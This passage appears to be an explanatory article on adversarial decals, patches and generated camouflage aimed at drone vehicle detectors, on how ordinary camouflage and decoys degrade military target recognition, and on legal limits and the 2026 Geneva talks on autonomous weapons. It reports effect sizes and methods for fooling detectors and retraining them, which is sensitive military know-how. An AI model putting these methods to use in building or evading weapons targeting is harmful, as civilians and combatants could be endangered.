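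The main test used 2,534 views of three vehicles in a computer-rendered city. None of these vehicles had been used to compute the decals. The researchers counted how often a detector that had found a vehicle in the clean image missed it after they added a decal. They repeated the test with an ordinary cargo marking of the same size.

| Detector | Ordinary marking | Optimized, any color | Optimized, printable colors | Largest gain over marking |
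|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 0.034 | 0.053 | 0.051 | 0.019 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.011 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 0.021 |
| FCOS | 0.049 | 0.068 | 0.053 | 0.019 |
| YOLOv8n | 0.037 | 0.063 | 0.041 | 0.026 |

The largest gain, 0.026, means only 26 more hidden vehicles per thousand. The program used RetinaNet's weights to compute the decals, but RetinaNet was no easier to fool than the other detectors. For every detector, at least a third of the optimized decal's success came from having a decal on the vehicle, whatever its pattern. For FCOS, when the decal used printable colors, the share was more than nine tenths.

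These gains are much smaller than the 56-point gap that Adhikari and colleagues found between patch and noise. The two studies used different measures, targets and detectors, so they are not directly comparable, but realistic limits on the pattern probably explain part of the difference. Shrestha and colleagues tested those limits on SegFormer-B0, a segmentation model that labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes. With a smaller decal, success fell from 0.042 to 0.001 when they applied all the limits.

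The full-size decal did better against this model, but only at close range and from almost directly above. In near-vertical views, its success rate fell from 0.691 at 19–30 m to 0.036 at 50–63 m. Across all heights, it fell from 0.289 within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees. The four detectors showed no clear trend with angle, perhaps because the decal had so little effect on them. An attacking drone would see the decal more sharply as it came closer, but in a shallow dive it would see the roof from well off vertical.

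The researchers also found that averaging over many images makes a patch usable in practice but removes most of its effect. A patch computed for a single image stopped SegFormer-B0 from detecting 47% of the vehicle's pixels outside the patch. For a patch that had to work on every vehicle, from every height and in every position, the figure was only 6.5%, and for the printable version it was 3%.

### No success in 21 printed trials

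For the physical test, Shrestha and colleagues stuck printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them with and without the decals. A model up close fills as many pixels as a real vehicle far away, so they could scale the distances to match real heights. Of the 24 pairs of photographs, 21 fell within the range of heights in the simulation. RetinaNet found the vehicle in all 21 despite the decal.

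If the true success rate were $p$, the chance of no success in 21 independent trials would be $(1-p)^{21}$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/21} \approx 0.133.$$

The test is therefore evidence against a success rate of one in five, but it does not rule out one in ten. It also cannot show that printing weakened the decal, because the decal hid only 5.1% of vehicles from RetinaNet in the simulation, and at that rate 21 trials would produce no successes about a third of the time. The photographs also came from only seven camera poses. If each pose counts as one trial, the upper bound on the success rate rises to about 0.35.

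The decal hid a vehicle in one photograph, lowering the vehicle's score from 0.570 to 0.356. The photograph was taken from closer than the simulated range, so the researchers left it out of the bound, but it fits the pattern of decals working better close up.

The bound applies only to model vehicles photographed indoors and on a driveway, from almost directly above. Shrestha and colleagues warn against citing it as evidence about real vehicles outdoors.

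### Camouflage over the whole vehicle

Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, change the vehicle's whole surface, whereas a roof decal changes only a small part of what is visible to the detector. They trained an image generator to repaint a vehicle in a photograph so that it keeps its shape, resembles its surroundings and gets a low score from the detector. One version copies the ground right next to the vehicle, and the other copies something common in that kind of scene, such as trees for a parking lot, so that the vehicle would not need new paint at every stop.

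On aerial images from New Zealand, the average precision of Faster R-CNN fell from 98.3% to 18.3% with the first version and to 27.5% with the second. Repainting the cars to match the scene without optimizing against the detector left average precision between 77% and 92%, so most of the drop came from the optimization. Camouflage optimized against Faster R-CNN also worked against other detectors, reducing the average precision of YOLOv8 from 95.4% to 19.3%.

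These effects are much larger than those of a roof decal, but the generator's task was easier. It makes a new pattern for each photograph, while a decal has to work in all of them. It also edits enlarged images, so its patterns can contain detail that the original aerial camera could not have recorded.

The physical test kept some of these advantages. Fang and colleagues projected images onto 18 cm model cars fixed to a whiteboard in a nearly dark room, and photographed them with a phone held close to the projector. They computed the camouflage from one such photograph, projected it back onto the same car and took another. All nine aerial examples fell below the detector's threshold. If the trials were independent, nine out of nine would imply a true success rate of at least 0.72. A bigger weakness than the small sample is that the test left out most of what makes the problem hard, including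 ink, daylight and a moving camera.

The threshold was also very high, at 0.948, because that value had given the best results on ordinary images. Cars with the scene-based camouflage scored up to 0.55, so a detector with a threshold of 0.4 might have reported some of them.

| Test | Pattern | Vehicle | View | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hartnett and colleagues | Prints up to 1.2 m square | Real Jeep | Drone, mostly at 120 m | No working frame in 22 videos |
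| Woo and Lee | Roof sheets, strips around the car | Three real cars | About 40 and 60 m up | Scores at 0.20–0.75 of normal |
| Shrestha and colleagues | Printed decals | Two die-cast models | Scaled to 21–49 m, near vertical | 0 of 21 hidden |
| Fang and colleagues | Projection over the whole car | 18 cm model cars | Phone beside the projector | 9 of 9 below threshold |

The strongest physical result comes from the test least like a battlefield. None of these four tests used a drone to film a full-size vehicle painted all over with camouflage. Yan and colleagues came closer by printing patterned clothing and using a drone to film one person wearing it outdoors. They report that the clothing remained effective as the pose, angle and distance changed, but a result for a person in a shirt and trousers may not apply to a truck.

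### Finding the patch instead of the vehicle

Even a patch that works may give the vehicle away, because most patches are brightly patterned squares that stand out from the landscape. *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (Van Etten, 2022) tested this by digitally adding 24 patches to cars, vans, trucks and buses in drone images. The patches lowered the vehicle detector's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.55 to 0.38. Van Etten then trained a second detector to detect patches, using only ten of the 24, and it reached an average F1 of 0.68. An enemy running both detectors would therefore find the patches more reliably than the vehicles without them.

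Larger and more opaque patches hid vehicles better but were also easier for a patch detector to find. Two black-and-white patches were exceptions. They lowered the vehicle score to 0.25 and 0.38, while the patch detector scored only 0.13 and 0.12 on them. Van Etten suspects that they looked too different from the detector's ten training examples. If so, a patch detector works best against patterns similar to those it was trained on, and an army could regain some advantage by changing its designs.

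Shrestha and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that patterns designed within the limits of printers and cameras may also be harder to find, since they contain less of the fine detail that some defenses detect. Camouflage that matches the scene should also stand out less to people. In a survey by Fang and colleagues, participants chose the team's scene-based camouflage over two older methods as the best match 85% of the time. But the participants already knew where the vehicle was and only compared its colors and textures with a reference picture, so the survey did not test whether people would overlook it.

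## Misidentification by target recognition software and autonomous weapons

Printed patterns have worked poorly on real vehicles, and computing one requires a copy of a detector. Branches and netting require no computation and can still make recognition software fail, because a detector trained on pictures of bare howitzers may have had no examples of howitzers under hay. Engineers call this distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it processes in use. It is a basic problem for automatic target recognition (ATR), software that detects and classifies military targets in sensor data.

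### Branches and nets

In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), mostly from the Dutch research organization TNO, measured how ordinary military camouflage affects a vehicle detector's performance. They trained the detector to tell 15 types of military vehicle apart, using 24 photographs of each type without camouflage. It reached a mean average precision of 86.6 out of 100 on 190 new photographs of seven of these types without camouflage, and 56.8 on 303 photographs of the same seven types with camouflage.

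Most of these photographs were close-ups taken from the ground, and the vehicles stayed clearly visible under their covers, but their types were hard to identify. Six of the seven types have a similar layout of hull, tracks, turret and barrel, and leaves hide the details that distinguish them. In a weapon, misidentifying the type could be as bad as failing to detect the vehicle, since the seven include both the Russian T-90 tank and the German Leopard 2, which Ukraine uses. The test does not measure how often a drone would fail to detect a camouflaged vehicle, which it would view from above and at a much smaller size.

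The team then used an image generator to add camouflage to the training photographs and retrained the detector with one synthetic picture for every three real ones. For comparison, they also laid plain black bars across the photographs.

| Training pictures | No camouflage | All camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multi-spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered vehicles only | 86.6 | 56.8 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
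| With black bars added | 87.5 | 62.6 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| With generated camouflage added | 87.7 | 69.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |

Training with the generated camouflage recovered 13.1 of the 29.8 lost points. Training with black bars, which look nothing like camouflage, recovered 5.8, so a fair part of the gain came from training on partly hidden vehicles.

Multi-spectral covers, which are meant to hide a vehicle from thermal and other sensors as well as ordinary cameras, were the exception. The generator could not depict them convincingly, and the detector's score on them did not improve; it fell slightly, but within the variation between training runs. After the team tuned the generator on 14 real photographs of them, the score rose to 76.5.

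These results come from one detector and a small set of pictures from the web, but they suggest that an attacker can prepare for common kinds of camouflage without photographing any camouflaged enemy vehicles. Unusual covers should stay effective longer. For instance, an attacker could easily add the tires on Russian bombers to training pictures, but only after someone had noticed them.

### Detectors without military training

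Stein and colleagues started from pictures of military vehicles. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) instead tested eight families of freely available detectors that had learned from everyday images. They used 3,316 frames from 80 videos recorded in France and Norway for STORE, a project with European Union defense funding. The footage shows people, cars and vans as well as T-72 tanks, self-propelled howitzers and other armored vehicles, some of them partly behind trees. Only the project's partners have the footage, so none of the detectors can have been trained on it.

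The best detector, a version of RT-DETR, reached an average precision of 29.3%. Extra training on drone pictures of Chinese cities raised a smaller version's average precision from 17.5% to 27.1% on the aerial footage, but lowered it from 26.9% to 18.9% on footage from the ground. Small objects seen from the air, less than about 32 by 32 pixels, were the hardest to detect. On a stricter measure that also counts how tightly the boxes fit, no detector reached 10% on them, while the best score for large objects was 58.9%.

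Some of these errors would hardly matter in use. For example, the detectors sometimes drew a box around a tank that left out its barrel, which could count as a miss. But the task was easier than real target recognition, because Liezenga and colleagues merged all vehicles into one class, so the detectors did not have to tell a tank from a van. The researchers note that a person would still have to judge whether the vehicle was a threat.

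Armies with their own labeled footage, such as Ukraine's, should get better results. The finding matters more for anyone who builds a weapon from publicly available components. If the weapon's software has only a "vehicle" class, it cannot distinguish a civilian van from a military vehicle.

### How decoys lower precision

Neither test included decoys, which make a detector's reports less trustworthy even if the detector does not change at all. Suppose that a detector flags 90% of the real vehicles it sees and 80% of the decoys. If $\pi$ is the share of objects that are real, then

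$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.9\,\pi}{0.9\,\pi + 0.8\,(1-\pi)}.$$

For 1,000 objects this gives:

| Real vehicles | Decoys | Real vehicles flagged | Decoys flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 | 810 | 80 | 91% |
| 500 | 500 | 450 | 400 | 53% |

Recall is 90% in both rows. Only the enemy's behavior has changed, but almost half of the reports in the second row are false. To bring precision back to 91%, the detector would have to flag about 9% of the decoys instead of 80%.

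The numbers are invented, but the even split is plausible because the BBC reported that at least half of some types of weapon deployed in Ukraine are imitations. A precision figure from a test range with few decoys would therefore greatly overstate precision at the front, even if the engineers measured it honestly.

### From decoys to civilians

The same kind of error that wastes a munition on a plywood decoy can kill people if software mistakes a tractor or a truck for a target. A detector scores how closely an object resembles a target, and a plywood gun and a farmer's tractor can both resemble one. A weapon that fires on a match could therefore fire on either.

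Russian operators had chosen the target in the July 2026 attack in Zaporizhzhia that killed three civilians, so it is not an example of misidentification by software. There is no documented case of an autonomous weapon mistaking a tractor for a tank. The argument that this could happen is based on how detectors work.

One objection is that a detector should make far fewer mistakes about civilian vehicles than about decoys. Decoy makers imitate targets deliberately and can change their designs after each software update. Civilian vehicles such as tractors are not designed to fool a detector, and engineers can find as many pictures of them as they want for training.

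Target recognition software that rarely mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones can still produce mostly false reports where civilian vehicles are far more numerous. For example, if a road has 10 military vehicles and 990 civilian ones, a detector that flags 90% of the military vehicles and 1% of the civilian ones would report 9 military vehicles and about 10 civilian ones, so more than half of its reports would be wrong. If it flagged only 0.1% of the civilian vehicles, about one report in ten would be wrong.

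Extra sensors are more useful for detecting decoys than for telling civilian vehicles from military ones. A thermal camera exposes a cold plywood gun, but a tractor has a warm engine and moves like any other vehicle. Some civilian vehicles also match military ones exactly. A fuel truck that supplies a brigade may be the same model as one that supplies a village, differing only in its cargo and destination, which a detector cannot determine from the truck's shape.

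Maurin, whose company makes decoys, hypothesizes that a new decoy may work on first exposure, but that a system trained on confirmed examples will label it as a fake. Maurin also hypothesizes that even a decoy the software rejects may use up some of the software's capacity or an analyst's attention. If this is right, retraining would gradually expose old decoys, but it would not distinguish between two identical fuel trucks.

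Cost can also push an attacker toward firing on weak evidence. If a munition costs $m$, a target is worth $V$, and the chance that it is real is $p$, a strike pays for itself on average when

$$p > \frac{m}{V}.$$

On price alone, firing a $35,000 Lancet at a possible $3.5 million target is worthwhile if the chance that the target is real is above 1%. Firing at those odds may be sensible in a field that contains only guns and plywood copies, but it would be monstrous if farmers were in the same field. Enemy camouflage adds to the pressure to fire at unlikely targets, because it gives the attacker a reason to lower the detection threshold.

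### What a human check adds

The usual safeguard is a person who confirms the target before the weapon strikes. How much this helps depends on whether the person makes the same mistakes as the software.

In the invented example, the detector flagged 450 real vehicles and 400 decoys, a precision of 53%. If an operator then approves 95% of the real vehicles and 30% of the decoys, precision rises to 78%. If the operator approves the same share of real vehicles but 80% of the decoys, it rises only to 57%.

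A human check on the software may plausibly fail against decoys, because most of those in Ukraine were designed to fool a person looking at a screen. Adding people does not help if they all rely on the same picture. The Russian ships that fired at wooden HIMARS launchers, for example, had no better view than the drone crews. A check is much more useful if the operator has information the software lacks, such as a report from another unit or the fact that a gun has not moved for a week.

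People are better at catching mistakes that only software would make than mistakes they would make themselves. Few pilots with a clear picture and a moment to look would mistake a tractor for a howitzer. Human confirmation should therefore do more to protect civilians than to keep the attacker from wasting munitions on decoys. This is an inference from the kinds of error involved, and nobody has measured it in the field.

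Some arrangements weaken the operator's check on the software. An operator who sees only the software's detections can reject a false positive but cannot catch a false negative. A label on the screen may also influence the operator's judgment, an effect known as automation bias. With lock-on, the drone may lose its link after the operator has approved the target, and the operator then cannot call off the strike even if a civilian car is beside the target.

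### The duty to verify

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military targets. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not. If they doubt whether a person is a civilian, they must treat that person as one. The certainty required of an attacker does not depend on the price of the munition.

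The same treaty lists decoys and camouflage among the permitted ruses of war. A crew that destroys a plywood howitzer, honestly believing it is real, wastes a munition but does not break the law. If the crew hits a tractor by mistake, the legality of the strike depends on what the crew could feasibly have checked first.

A commander who activates an autonomous weapon cannot check each target, and so has to judge beforehand whether the software will distinguish targets from civilians in that place. A general accuracy figure is not enough for this judgment, because the software's precision also depends on how many decoys and civilian vehicles are in the area and whether the enemy has changed its camouflage since the software was last trained.

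### The Geneva talks

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. In September 2026, its group of experts agreed on a list of elements for future rules. *Consensus in Geneva* (The Hague Insider, 2026) presents the list as a possible basis for global rules. The fullest account of the elements is a Japanese news report, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

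The elements cover weapons that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention. They exclude attacks whose planner or operator decides on the specific target and the timing. Under that wording, a Hornet whose operator confirms each vehicle is not covered. The Zaporizhzhia drone is harder to classify because people chose the gas station, but the software was meant to choose the point of impact.

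States are to keep autonomous weapons under responsible human command, guard against automation bias and biased data, and limit the types of target, the duration and the area of an operation. Limiting target types does little if the software gets the type wrong. Limiting the area protects civilians more reliably, because a weapon confined to an area with few civilians has fewer chances to hit one, whatever its error rate.

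The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people or whose behavior users cannot predict, and restricts the rest. It complained in a working paper that the experts had only confirmed general principles of law and had agreed on no specific bans or limits. The proposed ban on unpredictable weapons is directly relevant to target recognition, because a detector that loses 30 points when its targets are covered with branches and nets is hard to predict, at least for a user who has not tested it on camouflaged targets.

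In a paper of November 4, the United States argued for a non-binding text because states could revise it as technology changes and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The claim about civilians could be true, but establishing it would require comparing software and human pilots on the same scenes, which neither Stein and colleagues nor Liezenga and colleagues did.

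The convention's review conference ended early on November 21, 2026, without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Farge, 2026) reports that about 100 states had wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. Some formal meetings were also cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure.

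The conference instead told the experts to write a text by consensus, report in 2028 and recommend whether the text should be binding. Their next session starts on March 1, 2027. This goes beyond their previous task, which was to list elements. Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called it "a significant step forward" in a statement that *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

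A single state can block the recommendation in 2028. Farge reports that some observers and former military officials therefore want states to consider a process outside the convention. Such a process may have enough support, since a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5 in October to call for negotiations, with Russia and the United States voting against. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, so a treaty without Russia would place no new limits on the drones Russia flies over Ukraine.
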